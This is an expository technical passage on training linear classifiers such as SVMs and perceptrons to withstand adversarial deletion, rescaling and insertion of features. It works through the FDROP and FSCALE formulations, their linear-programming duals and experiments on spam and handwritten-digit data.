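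Choosing the best K features separately for each example makes the inner problem easy to solve by ranking, but the objective in w remains non-convex. The usual version, which chooses one set of features for all examples, is still a research topic. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) formulates it as an SVM with a limit on the number of active features, which requires binary variables. The survey covers solution methods from a 2007 branch-and-bound search, which rules out whole groups of feature sets, to a 2025 method that obtains tighter bounds by convex relaxation.

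Because FDROP avoids this difficulty, Globerson and Roweis suggested using it to select features, by choosing those that the attacker deletes most often. They report that in initial evaluations it performed similarly to InfoGain, a standard way of ranking features, but they give no figures. They also caution that the features whose removal does the most harm may not be the most informative on their own.

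Their pictures of handwritten digits show what the attacker removes. After training with K = 50, they deleted the 50 pixels with the largest contributions from individual images. A 5 then looked like a 3, an 8 like a 5, and a 9 like a 7. The deleted pixels were the ones that distinguished the two digits in each pair.

### Tests with random deletions

Globerson and Roweis tested FDROP with K = 1 on synthetic data with 20 features, the first of which was dominant. An ordinary SVM made more errors the more often that feature was missing, while FDROP's error rate stayed roughly constant. During training, the attacker deleted the first feature in every positive example where it had the value 1. The test suits FDROP unusually well, because the test data lose at most one feature and FDROP was trained to withstand losing that one.

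Their main experiment used pairs of MNIST digits, such as 4 and 9. They kept the 12 pairs on which an ordinary SVM had an error rate above 5%, and trained on 50 intact images of each digit. They then deleted between 0 and 150 pixels from each of 300 test images, and repeated the procedure on 20 random subsets of the data. Both classifiers made more errors as the number of deleted pixels grew, but FDROP's error rate rose more slowly.

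The attacker in this experiment was much weaker than the one in the training objective. Dekel and colleagues, who later repeated the protocol, describe it as deleting nonzero features uniformly at random. Random deletions remove both helpful and harmful contributions. In the four-feature example with weights (2, 1, −1, 0.5), two random deletions leave an average margin of 1.25. Only one of the six possible pairs, the one a worst-case attacker would choose, makes the margin negative. The experiment therefore shows that training against worst-case deletion also helps when features are lost at random, but it does not measure how FDROP performs against an attacker who knows the weights.

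The difference between random and chosen deletions also explains why the best K was much smaller than the number of deleted pixels. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 pixels missing, the error rate fell as K rose to 25. On average across the digit pairs, the best K was roughly 10 to 20 and grew with the number of deletions.

Under a similar theorem from Bertsimas and colleagues, a solution that withstands changes to any K coefficients of a constraint also withstands random changes to all m uncertain coefficients, except with probability at most exp(−K²/2m). For m = 100 and K = 25, the bound is about 4%. The theorem assumes that the changes are independent and equally likely in either direction, so it does not apply to deletions, which always move a value to zero.

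Globerson and Roweis chose K separately for each digit pair and each number of deletions, using 200 held-out images with the same deletions as the test images. This made the comparison with the SVM fair, but FDROP's error curve therefore does not describe a single classifier. Each point assumes that the designer knows how many pixels will fail and has labelled examples of the damage, and a camera designer who must fix K before any pixel fails would lack both. The experiment also does not show how much a badly chosen K would reduce accuracy.

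The two spam experiments used even less training data, 50 messages each, with 200 held-out messages and 300 test messages. One used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 messages with 57 features. The other used a private collection of 5,000 messages with 185 features from the mailbox of one of the researchers. On Spambase, FDROP made fewer errors than the SVM even before any deletions. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the data may have changed over time or that the SVM overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in the small training set. On the private collection, FDROP was better for up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than labelling every message as legitimate, which gives an error rate of about 40%.

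Dekel and colleagues repeated these tests on Spambase and on the digits 4 and 7. Their method, which limits the size of each weight, made clearly fewer errors than FDROP and the SVM. Training for random deletions can also work better than training for the worst case when features are deleted at random. In another MNIST test with random deletions, *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015) found that an SVM trained on random deletions outperformed FDROP once more than 10% of the features were missing.

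### Tests without random deletions

For the spam experiment in the *Dataset Shift* chapter, Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis trained on 4,000 messages from one inbox and tested on 7,500 messages from three others, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words. They deleted nothing from the test data, which differed from the training data because different people had received the messages. FDROP, with K = 14 chosen on a separate tuning dataset, labelled 86.63% of the test messages correctly, compared with 77.20% for the ordinary SVM.

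This is stronger evidence of practical value than the tests with artificial deletions, because the change in the data was real. But it comes from one dataset, and it does not show that missing words caused the SVM's extra errors, since a classifier that relies on more words may also cope better with other differences between inboxes. The chapter acknowledges that FDROP can reduce accuracy when features do not disappear or when training data are plentiful, and addresses this by including K = 0, the ordinary SVM, among the values tried on held-out data.

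A model can perform well on average under random deletions and still have a serious weakness. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues showed this in *Admissable* (2026) for reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error. They trained neural networks to control three simulated walking robots while one sensor reading was missing, the same one throughout each trial run. This corresponds to uniform deletion with K = 1. They chose the missing reading at random in one version of the training, and in the other they more often chose readings whose absence had done the most damage.

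Stahlhofen and colleagues then measured how well each robot walked without the reading it needed most. The robots trained on the more damaging deletions did better in all three cases, and their advantage was larger for robots with more sensor readings. The largest robot had 105 readings, and its randomly trained version performed extremely badly without the worst one, even though it had been trained with many different readings missing. The robots used neural networks rather than SVMs, and the training only approximated the worst case, but the comparison distinguishes robustness to random deletion from robustness to worst-case deletion, which the original FDROP experiments did not.

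In 2009, Dekel and colleagues tested FDROP against deletions chosen by a simulated attacker. For each test example, the attacker ranked the features by their contributions and deleted the largest positive ones until the budget ran out. FDROP made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM on Spambase and on a set of 569 breast cancer cases. On MNIST, when every pixel counted equally towards the budget, even a small budget severely reduced the accuracy of FDROP, the SVM and the classifiers that Dekel and colleagues had designed for this kind of attack.

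## Unequal feature values and bounded weights

In FDROP, all features are equally hard for the attacker to delete. Dekel and colleagues let a designer treat some features as harder to delete than others. They also replaced the SVM's penalty on squared weights with a limit on the size of each weight. Researchers studying regularisation, which means restricting the weights during training, have explained which attacks such a limit protects against.

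### Deletions with different costs

Each feature j has a value v_j, which represents its importance or the cost of obtaining it, such as the price of a medical test. These values are unrelated to the variables v_ij in the FDROP program. The attacker may delete any set of features whose total value is at most N. If every feature has value 1, N is the same as the budget K.

Let J be the set of features that survive and V(J) their total value. Let P be the total value of all the features minus N, which is the least that can survive. Leaving out the bias, which the attacker cannot delete, the training problem is

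minimise over w and ξ:  (1/n) · Σ_i ξ_i

subject to, for every example i, every feature j and every set J with V(J) ≥ P:

- Σ_{j in J} y_i·w_j·x_ij ≥ V(J)/P − ξ_i
- ξ_i ≥ 0
- −C ≤ w_j ≤ C

This is a linear program. C is now the largest absolute value a weight may have, instead of a multiplier on the loss, and weights within that limit incur no penalty. This is usually called L∞ regularisation, after the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute entry of a vector.

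The required margin, V(J)/P, is 1 when the attacker spends the whole budget and higher when more features survive. With four features of value 1 and N = 1, it is 4/3 before a deletion and 1 after. Dekel and colleagues wanted the classifier to be more confident when it has more information. They considered this reasonable if the features are redundant, meaning that many carry overlapping information, and without redundancy no classifier could withstand deletion.

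When all values are 1, the higher requirement affects only examples that already fail the full attack. Suppose an example keeps a margin of at least 1 after the worst K deletions. The contributions of the d − K surviving features then average at least 1/(d − K), and every deleted feature contributed at least that much. Restoring a deleted feature raises the required margin by 1/(d − K), so the actual margin rises by at least as much.

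### From exponentially many constraints to a compact program

The program needs a separate constraint for every set of features the attacker can leave. For Spambase, with 57 features of value 1 and N = 10, there are about 43 billion ways to delete ten features from each message.

Dekel and colleagues avoided this with the same two steps as in FDROP, a relaxation followed by linear programming duality. Each surviving feature adds y·w_j·x_j to the margin but also raises the required margin by v_j/P. The attacker therefore wants to keep the features for which the difference, y·w_j·x_j − v_j/P, has the smallest total, as long as their total value is at least P. The best relaxed attack deletes features in order of their contribution per unit of value, and splits at most one, the feature at which the budget runs out. Replacing this problem by its dual gives

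minimise over w, ξ, t and u:  (1/n) · Σ_i ξ_i

subject to, for every example i and feature j:

- ξ_i ≥ Σ_j u_ij − P·t_i
- u_ij ≥ t_i·v_j − (y_i·w_j·x_ij − v_j/P)
- ξ_i, t_i and u_ij ≥ 0
- −C ≤ w_j ≤ C

The variable t_i is a cut-off. The attacker deletes features whose difference per unit of value is above t_i and leaves those below it. For Spambase, the program has 59 variables per message in addition to the weights, instead of billions of constraints.

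If every value is 0 or 1 and N is a whole number, the attacker gains nothing by deleting part of a feature, so the compact program gives an optimal solution to the original one. With other values, the relaxed attacker can be stronger than the real one. Suppose three features each have a value of 2, N is 3, and the contributions are 1, 1 and −0.5. The real attacker can delete only one feature, which leaves a margin of 0.5. The required margin is 4/3, so the loss is 0.83. The relaxed attacker also deletes half of the second feature, which leaves a margin of 0. The required margin is then 1, so the loss is 1.

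The compact program therefore never underestimates the loss. Dekel and colleagues proved that its optimal value exceeds the original program's by at most C if no example's feature vector is longer than 1. This is because the attacker splits at most one feature per example, and that feature can contribute at most C. The bound is informative only if C is well below 1, the loss at which mistakes begin, and a classifier with such a small C needs many features to reach a margin of 1. In Dekel and colleagues' earlier version, from 2008, the designer also chooses a margin parameter γ, and the bound is C/γ.

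### A perceptron that trains on what survives

The compact program is still very large for big datasets, and solving it for MNIST required a server with 16 GB of memory. Dekel and colleagues' second method needs very little memory because it processes one example at a time. It adapts the perceptron, a 1958 algorithm that adjusts the weights after each mistake.

All weights start at zero. For each training example, the algorithm finds the deletion that causes the largest loss, again requiring a margin of V(J)/P. If the loss is zero, the weights stay the same. Otherwise, the algorithm adds τ·y·x_j to the weight of each surviving feature and leaves the other weights unchanged. It then resets any weight above C to C and any below −C to −C. The step size τ is C·√((d + 1)/(2n)). The final classifier uses the average of all the weight vectors produced during training, which allowed Dekel and colleagues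 to prove statistical guarantees for it, as they did for the linear program.

For example, let x = (1, 1, 1, 1), y = +1 and τ = 0.1, with current weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). If the attacker may delete one feature, it deletes the first, and the rest give a margin of only 0.4. The update changes the weights to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). The attacker deletes the features the classifier relies on most, so their weights stop growing while the others catch up.

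### Tests against a greedy attacker

A synthetic test shows that an ordinary SVM can fail badly. Dekel and colleagues generated 1,000 examples with 20 features and flipped each label with probability 0.2. They then added two copies of the resulting label as extra features. When they removed one copy from the test data, neither the SVM nor the linear program made any errors. When they removed both, the SVM's error rate rose to 0.477, close to guessing, because it had put nearly all its weight on the two copies. The linear program's error rate was 0.22, close to the best possible.

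The designer's knowledge helped in this test. The two copies had a value of 10 each, and the other features had a value of 1. N was 20, exactly enough to delete both copies. But the result does not show that unequal values are necessary, because an attacker who can delete any two features would also choose the copies. Dekel and colleagues did not include FDROP in this test.

A second experiment included FDROP and varied the quality of redundant features. The data started as points in three dimensions that a plane could separate. Each point was turned into 40 features, any three of which were enough to separate the classes, and random noise was then added, more to some features than to others. The SVM concentrated much of its weight on a few highly informative features. The linear program withstood deletion much better than the SVM and about as well as FDROP. It did better than FDROP when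 the attacker replaced features with random noise instead of deleting them.

The main experiments used the breast cancer data, Spambase and two sets of handwritten digits, MNIST and the 9,298-image USPS. For each digit set, Dekel and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the 45 pairs of digits. As with FDROP, the simulated attacker deleted the most damaging features first, but here it ranked them by contribution divided by value.

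| Dataset | Features | New methods compared with FDROP, under deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | About the same |
| Spambase | 57 | About the same |
| USPS | 256 | Clearly fewer errors |
| MNIST | 784 | Clearly fewer errors |

On all four datasets, both new methods made fewer errors than the SVM under deletion. When the attacker replaced features with noise, both methods again beat FDROP on the two digit sets, but all the methods did equally well on the breast cancer data. The linear program was generally more accurate under deletion and the perceptron under noise. Dekel and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, while the two smaller datasets leave little room for improvement.

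The digit results depend on how Dekel and colleagues set the feature values. Since even a small budget had ruined every classifier on MNIST when all pixels had equal values, they based the values on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. For each pixel, they found the brightness threshold that revealed most about the label and used that amount of information as the pixel's value. They then scaled the values to add up to d, the number of pixels, so a budget of 10 covers ten pixels of average value but fewer informative ones. The gain on MNIST is therefore against an attacker who must use more of the budget on the pixels that matter most. This would be realistic if, as they suggest, a designer fitted more reliable sensors at the important positions. But an ordinary camera fault can just as easily affect an informative pixel, and a spammer can easily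 misspell "refinance", however informative the word is.

The comparison also does not show what caused the gain over FDROP. The new methods took into account the feature values that limited the attacker, whereas FDROP assumes that all features have equal value. The new methods also capped the weights. On Spambase, the calculated values were nearly equal and the gain disappeared. This is consistent with the use of unequal values having caused the gain, but also with Dekel and colleagues' explanation.

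### Why limits on changes become penalties on weights

The effect of a limit on the weights is easier to analyse for an attacker who shifts features instead of deleting them. Suppose the attacker can add any vector δ to x whose norm, written ‖δ‖, is at most r. The new margin is

y(w·(x + δ)) = y(w·x) + y(w·δ)

Only the last term depends on the attack. The largest value of w·δ over all shifts with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 is the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖_*. A shift r times as long changes the score by up to r times as much. A shift and its opposite have the same norm, so the attacker can make the term equally negative whatever the label. The worst margin is therefore y(w·x) − r‖w‖_*, and the worst-case hinge loss is

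max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + r‖w‖_*)

The dual norm depends on how the attacker's limit measures a shift:

| Limit on the shift | Attacker's best use of it | Amount subtracted from the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature changes by at most r (L∞ norm) | Change every feature by r | r · Σ_j \|w_j\| |
| The shift has length at most r (L2 norm) | Shift in the direction of w or its opposite | r · √(Σ_j w_j²) |
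| The absolute changes add up to at most r (L1 norm) | Spend everything on the feature with the largest weight | r · max_j \|w_j\| |

In this calculation, every example has its own allowance r, and the penalty appears inside its hinge loss. An example adds nothing to the objective if its margin is large enough to keep the hinge loss at zero under the worst shift. The ordinary SVM has a single penalty outside the sum, which applies whatever the margins are.

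The result of Xu and colleagues for an attacker with one shared allowance is a special case of a theorem that identifies a whole class of attackers for which the penalty moves outside. Let U be a bounded set of shifts that includes zero and is symmetric, in the sense that it can raise any linear score by as much as it can lower it. The attacker must at least be able to choose one training example and apply any shift in U to it. At most, the attacker may divide this power among the examples, moving example i by a fraction α_i of a shift in U, where the fractions add up to 1. If no linear classifier gets all the training examples right, every attacker between these two extremes leads to the same problem:

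minimise over w:  max over δ in U of w·δ + Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·x_i))

As with the shared allowance, the attacker can do no better than to use all its power on one misclassified example. A fraction α_i of that power raises one hinge loss by at most α_i times the maximum of w·δ, so dividing it among examples gains nothing. If U contains all shifts of norm at most c, the first term is c‖w‖_*. Measuring shifts in the L2 norm gives the ordinary SVM, as before, and measuring them in the L1 norm gives an SVM with a penalty on its largest weight, which works like a limit on the weights.

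Xu and colleagues use this result to explain why separate allowances are pessimistic. If each of the n examples may move by c, the total movement can reach n·c, and the penalty can be up to n times as large. They note that an ordinary SVM often does better than one with separate allowances when the disturbances are random rather than malicious.

Recent work has studied the version with separate allowances in more detail. Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, derive its solution for L2 shifts. With the same r for every example, the weights are

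w = (1 − r·Σ_i α_i / ‖q‖) · q,  where q = Σ_i α_i·y_i·x_i

or zero if the factor in brackets is negative. Here α_i is again the multiplier of example i, between 0 and C, with C in its usual role as the weight on the hinge loss. In an ordinary SVM, w is q itself. Protection against L2 shifts multiplies all of q by a single factor, whereas the FDROP solution reduces the influence of each feature separately in each example, by the share that the attacker deletes. Nguyen and colleagues also use the formula to identify examples that cannot affect the solution, which made training on Spambase between 1.5 and 10 times faster.

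Two other papers adapt the sets of permitted changes to particular kinds of data. *A Robust Support Vector Machine Approach for Raman COVID-19 Data Classification* (2025) describes sets for noisy measurements, based on each of the three norms. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) treats data that must stay positive. It replaces the SVM's penalty with worst-case errors in the data, which had a similar effect in a small test with 50 training and 50 test samples of wine.

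For SVMs with kernels, the theorem describes shifts in the space where the kernel compares examples, not in the original features. Xu and colleagues show that protection in that space also gives some protection against small changes to the input. But a Gaussian kernel can always separate the training data, and the penalised objective is then only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) criticise this analysis for lacking experiments on robustness. They propose training on approximate worst-case changes to the original features, and show that the training problem remains convex when there are two classes.

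### Why no norm reproduces deletion

FDROP subtracts the sum of the K largest contributions from the margin, and this sum depends on the example as well as the weights. Under the original five-word filter with K = 1, the home-loan advertisement's margin falls by 2.0 when the spammer deletes "refinance". The legitimate newsletter's margin falls by 0.9 when "meeting" is deleted, and a message with none of the five words loses nothing. A norm penalty r‖w‖_* would be the same for all three. Reversing the sign of every weight also leaves any norm of w unchanged, but a deletion can then reduce the advertisement's margin by at most 0.9 instead of 2.0.

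Deletion differs because the attacker can only move a feature to zero, so the possible damage depends on the feature's current value. A limit on the number of altered features does not by itself cause this difference. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ₀-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that such a limit produces a set of changes that is neither convex nor smooth, unlike the sets in the table above. For a linear classifier, however, the worst case can still be a norm. If the attacker could shift any K features by up to 1 in either direction, the margin would fall by the sum of the K largest absolute weights, which is a norm of w.

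A norm can still limit how much deletions lower the margin. If no feature value exceeds 1 and no weight exceeds C in absolute value, each deletion lowers the margin by at most C, and K deletions by at most K·C. This also holds for examples outside the training data. But the bound can be far too high for an example with few useful features to delete, so Dekel and colleagues include the deletions in the training constraints as well as limiting the weights.

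### Sparse and dense weights

Weights are sparse if most are zero, and dense if most are not. Sparse classifiers are faster and easier to interpret, but deletion can harm them more. Suppose a classifier reaches a margin of 1 on an example through equal contributions from 100 features. Deleting five of them lowers the margin to 0.95. If the margin came equally from ten features, deleting five would lower it to 0.5, and if it came from only five, deleting them would lower it to 0. Dense weights help only if enough features are informative, since otherwise a limit on the weights forces the classifier to rely on less informative features.

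Protection against other changes can favour sparse weights. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies classifiers trained against small changes to every feature. One of its datasets has two examples, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both labelled +1, and the attacker can shift each feature by up to ¼. For each kind of attack, the table gives the weights with the smallest ‖w‖² that keep both margins at 1 or more under that attack, and the lower of the two resulting margins.

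| Trained to withstand | Weights | Margin after shifts of ¼ | Margin after one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shifts of up to ¼ | (4, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Deletion of one feature | (2, 4) | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first example, a shift of ¼ can cancel the second feature, so training against shifts gives that feature no weight. Deleting the first feature then leaves the classifier with no feature to use. Training against deletion gives the second feature the larger weight, because it must be able to replace the first.

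Similarly, the lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights, tends to set many weights to zero. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a proof by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that the lasso also solves a robust optimisation problem, and that its sparsity follows from this robustness. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that linear classifiers for MNIST digits tended to withstand small changes to every pixel better after most of their weights were set to zero. Against shifts of limited L2 length, the sparse classifiers did no better than the dense ones, or slightly worse.

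*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) compares SVMs that all use the ordinary hinge loss but have different penalties, which avoids the confounding in the digit experiments. For spam, the features recorded whether each of 200 words was present, and the attacker could add or remove a limited number of words. The SVM with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew, and it was also the most secure in a test on malicious PDF files. On digits, the ordinary SVM was more secure against shifts of limited L2 length. Both results agree with the dual norms. However, Demontis and colleagues chose the classifiers' settings by a criterion that rewarded even weights and sparsity as well as accuracy.

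Demontis and colleagues measured evenness as Σ_j |w_j| / (d · max_j |w_j|), which is 1 if all the weights have the same magnitude and 1/d if only one is nonzero. The original five-word filter scores 0.72, and the alternative with weights of 0.6 and −0.6 scores 1. To obtain classifiers that were both fairly secure and sparse, they penalized both the largest weight and the sum of the absolute weights. On the PDF files, this gave a classifier with less even weights than the ordinary SVM but better security. The evenness score counts all the weights, but only the weights of keywords that made a file look harmless mattered in that test, because the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them.

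## Rescaling features by bounded factors

Teo and colleagues extended FDROP from deletion to rescaling, in which a spammer keeps the same words but changes how often they occur, and named the result FSCALE. Its attacker may multiply up to K features of each example by factors between a lower bound l and an upper bound u, where l is at most 1 and u is at least 1. The perturbation set is

P(x) = all vectors (α_1·x_1, …, α_d·x_d) with l ≤ α_j ≤ u for every j and α_j ≠ 1 for at most K features

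With l = 0.5 and u = 1.5, for example, the attacker can halve a word's count or raise it by half.

Multiplying x_j by α_j also multiplies the feature's contribution, c_j = y·w_j·x_j, by α_j. The margin therefore falls by (1 − α_j)·c_j, which is largest at one end of the permitted range. If c_j is positive, the attacker does best with the factor l, and the margin falls by (1 − l)·c_j. If c_j is negative, the best factor is u, and the margin falls by (u − 1)·|c_j|. Let r_j be this largest reduction for feature j. The worst-case hinge loss is then

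max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + the sum of the K largest r_j)

Setting l = 0 and u = 1 gives deletion. Then r_j equals c_j for features with positive contributions and zero for all others, so the attacker deletes up to K features, those with the largest positive contributions. This is the version of FDROP with at most K deletions, because the attacker can leave a feature unchanged by choosing a factor of 1.

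### Finding the worst factors

Teo and colleagues find the worst factors with a greedy algorithm. It first sorts the contributions from most negative to most positive. At each of K steps, it compares the two ends of the list. Multiplying the most negative contribution by u would lower the margin by |c|(u − 1), and multiplying the most positive one by l would lower it by c(1 − l), where c is the contribution being changed. The algorithm makes the change that lowers the margin more and removes that feature from the list.

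A greedy algorithm finds the worst attack here because changing one feature of a linear classifier does not alter what any other feature contributes. That attack consists of the K largest separate reductions. Among contributions of the same sign, the one largest in magnitude gives the largest reduction, so the largest remaining reduction is always at one end of the list.

The example with x = (1, 1, 1, 1), y = +1 and weights (2, 1, −1, 0.5) has a margin of 2.5. The table shows the largest reduction in margin from rescaling each feature when l is 0.5.

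| Feature | Contribution | Largest reduction, u = 2 | Largest reduction, u = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With K = 2 and u = 2, the attacker halves the first feature and doubles the third, which lowers the margin to 0.5. With u = 8, the attacker again halves the first feature but multiplies the third by 8, and the margin falls to −5.5. Deleting two features from the same example would leave a margin of −0.5. The third feature has the wrong sign for this example, so the attacker gains nothing by deleting it, but scaling it up causes nearly all of the drop in the margin when u is 8.

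Sorting takes time proportional to d·log d, and each of the K steps after that needs only one comparison. With the 206,908 features of Teo and colleagues' spam experiment and K = 10, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁶ possible sets of features, far too many to try one by one. In practice a program can do less work than d·log d suggests, because words absent from a message contribute nothing and can be left out of the sort.

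### What a large upper factor does to the weights

During training, an example with a positive worst-case loss pulls the weights towards y·x′, where x′ is its most damaging version. If the attacker makes "meeting" appear eight times in an advertisement instead of once, the advertisement pulls that word's weight towards the spam side eight times as hard. A large u therefore heavily penalizes any weight on a word that also appears in messages of the other class.

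Suppose a word occurs once in each of p legitimate messages and q spam messages, all of these messages have positive losses, and the attacker rescales the word in every one. Giving the word a small weight of −a lowers the loss of each legitimate message by only l·a, because the attacker scales the word down there, and raises the loss of each spam message by u·a, because the attacker scales it up. The total loss falls only if p·l is greater than q·u, that is, if the word is more than u/l times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The same rule holds with the classes exchanged.

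With l = 0.5 and u = 8, the required ratio is 16. A word found in 100 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages would get a weight of zero, although it is good evidence that an ordinary SVM would use. A word found in 20 legitimate messages and no spam would keep some weight. The budget weakens this effect because the attacker can alter only K words in each message. But the attacker will alter words with the wrong sign where possible. With these bounds, halving a helpful word does more damage than inflating one with the wrong sign only if the helpful word's contribution is more than 14 times as large.

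### The spam experiment

Teo and colleagues tested FSCALE on 4,000 training messages and three test inboxes from the 2006 Discovery Challenge, a competition at the European Conference on Machine Learning (ECML). They later used the same data for FDROP in their chapter of the collection edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a classifier scores a random spam message higher than a random legitimate one, so guessing gives 50%. C is again the weight on the total loss, and equals 1/(λn), where λ is the constant that Teo and colleagues report.

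| Training loss | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) | K | l | u | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hinge loss | 74.75 | 83.63 | – | – | – | 0.05 |
| FDROP | 81.73 | 87.79 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| FSCALE | 83.71 | 89.14 | 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.025 |

Both worst-case losses beat the hinge loss on these messages. Teo and colleagues tested the differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the messages on which two classifiers disagree, and found a p-value below 10⁻³². They don't report a test between FSCALE and FDROP, which differ by about 150 correctly classified messages out of 7,500.

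The selected settings also complicate the comparison between FSCALE and FDROP. FSCALE includes deletion as a special case, but with l = 0.5 its attacker cannot delete anything. The FSCALE classifier, which performed better here, was trained mainly against repetition and lacked FDROP's protection against 14 missing words.

A filter can also ignore how often a word is repeated. For the later chapter, the same researchers recorded only whether each word was present and then scaled every message vector to length 1. This raised the ordinary SVM's AUC to 90.02%, slightly above FSCALE's on word counts, so changing the representation improved AUC about as much as changing the loss had. The SVM's accuracy was still well below FSCALE's. With the new representation, FDROP reached an AUC of 94.03% and beat the earlier FSCALE result on both AUC and accuracy.

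It is unclear which part of the new representation mattered. In a thesis on personal spam filters, Mojdeh ran an ordinary SVM on the same data and found that only replacing counts with presence brought no improvement. A likely cause is therefore the scaling to length 1 or the choice of C, which Mojdeh left at the software's default.

### A change of mailboxes

The challenge was about personalized filtering. Bickel (2006) explained in *ECML-PKDD Discovery Challenge 2006* that an email provider that doesn't want its users to have to label messages has to train its filter on public sources. The filter then has to work on inboxes that may not resemble those sources.

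The chapter by Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis describes the 4,000 training messages as coming from a single inbox, but according to Mojdeh's thesis, 2,000 were spam sent from blacklisted servers, 1,600 were legitimate messages from the public SpamAssassin collection, and 400 were newsletters in English and German. Junejo, Yousaf and Karim, in *A Two-Pass Statistical Approach for Automatic Personalized Spam Filtering*, counted about 2.8 million words in the training messages and 2.2 million in the test messages. The average message length therefore also differed, at roughly 690 words in training and 290 in testing.

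In *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector*, Pfahringer used the challenge's tuning data to measure how much such a change matters. An SVM trained and tested on different parts of the same 4,000 messages misclassified 0.95% of them. When it was trained on all 4,000 and tested on 2,500 messages from another mailbox, it misclassified 20.56%. The error rate of naive Bayes rose from 3.1% to 51.2%, about the same as random guessing. Pfahringer suggested that the classifiers had concentrated on words that were predictive in one mailbox but not in the other.

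The experiment therefore tests a shift between mailboxes rather than a deliberate attack. The spam came from real spammers who presumably wanted to get past filters, but none of them knew these classifiers' weights or edited messages in response to them. The legitimate mail also changed, and no attacker caused that. FSCALE is a reasonable defence here because it lets the counts change in both classes, but its accuracy of 83.71% is weak evidence of how it would perform against a spammer who had studied it.

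The shift was also larger than the one between ordinary users. An SVM that Mojdeh trained on the messages of some users of a mail server and tested on those of others had an AUC of about 99%. On the challenge data the same kind of SVM averaged 79.4%, close to the 76.5% from training on a 2005 collection and testing on one from 2007. Mojdeh considered the challenge data somewhat unrealistic because they came from such diverse sources. The inboxes may have been as artificial as those in a similar dataset from *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples*, for which Bickel and Scheffer assembled most of the accounts by combining the legitimate mail of one Enron employee with spam from an unrelated source.

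Three inboxes are also a small sample, however many messages they hold. Mojdeh's SVM had an AUC of 71% on one inbox and 90% on another. With that much variation between inboxes, FSCALE's 1.35-point lead over FDROP could easily disappear with a different choice of users. The very small p-value does not rule this out, because it only accounts for variation among messages.

Other methods did considerably better on the same inboxes. Junejo and colleagues, who won this part of the challenge, built a simple table of word weights from the training messages and used it to label the messages in each inbox. They then recalculated the weights from those labels and classified the inbox again. Their entry had an average AUC of 95.4%, and a version they later tuned more carefully reached 98.75%. But this method can't adapt until it has messages from the new inbox, which FSCALE doesn't need.

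### Words with a count of zero

Rescaling cannot turn a count of zero into a positive one, however large u is. FSCALE therefore covers the repetition of words already in a message but not the insertion of new ones, although Teo and colleagues motivated it partly by spammers who insert common words. For example, adding two copies of "draft" gets the home-loan advertisement past the original five-word filter, but the word contributes nothing to the advertisement's worst-case loss under FSCALE because the original message doesn't contain it.

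Leaving out insertions could make a filter easier to attack. Training with a large u moves weight away from words that occur in both classes and towards words that occur in only one. The simulated adversary cannot inflate a word that appears in legitimate mail but never in spam, because its count is zero in every spam training message. Lowd and Meek's attackers looked for this kind of word. Teo and colleagues did not test whether FSCALE is weaker than an ordinary SVM when such words are inserted into spam, but its loss does not discourage the classifier from relying on them.

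Multiplication models editing poorly even for words that are present. With u = 8, a word that occurs once can reach 8 copies and a word that occurs five times can reach 40, although a spammer can paste in either word as often as the other. With l = 0.5, a single occurrence can shrink to half a word, which no message can contain, but the spammer cannot delete the word, which is possible in practice. Setting l to 0 allows deletion, but adding new words requires a perturbation set that adds to counts instead of multiplying them.

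## Inserting features, and attacks by one class only

Insertion is easiest to analyse with binary features, where x_j is 1 if a word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. Inserting an absent word changes x_j from 0 to 1 and the margin by y·w_j. The attacker therefore inserts the absent words with the most negative y·w_j, and stops after K words or when no negative values remain. The worst-case hinge loss is

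max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s),  where s is the sum of the K largest values of max(0, −y·w_j) over features with x_j = 0

The example with weights (2, 1, −1, 0.5) had no absent features, so we add a fifth with weight −3 and value 0. With x = (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) and y = +1, the margin is still 2.5, but inserting the fifth feature lowers it to −0.5. Deletion and rescaling both leave a zero at zero, so this weight would not affect the worst case under FDROP or FSCALE.

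This directly applies the general loss of Teo and colleagues, with S as the set of all insertions of up to K features. Training therefore remains convex, and an example with a worst-case loss below 1 is classified correctly under every permitted insertion.

### One budget for insertions and deletions

A spammer can also combine deletions and insertions. Deleting a present feature lowers the margin by y·w_j, and inserting an absent one lowers it by −y·w_j, so either edit lowers it by y·w_j·(2x_j − 1). The spammer makes up to K edits, choosing those with the largest values and leaving out any that would raise the margin.

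| Feature | Weight | Value | Possible edit | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Delete | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Delete | 1 |
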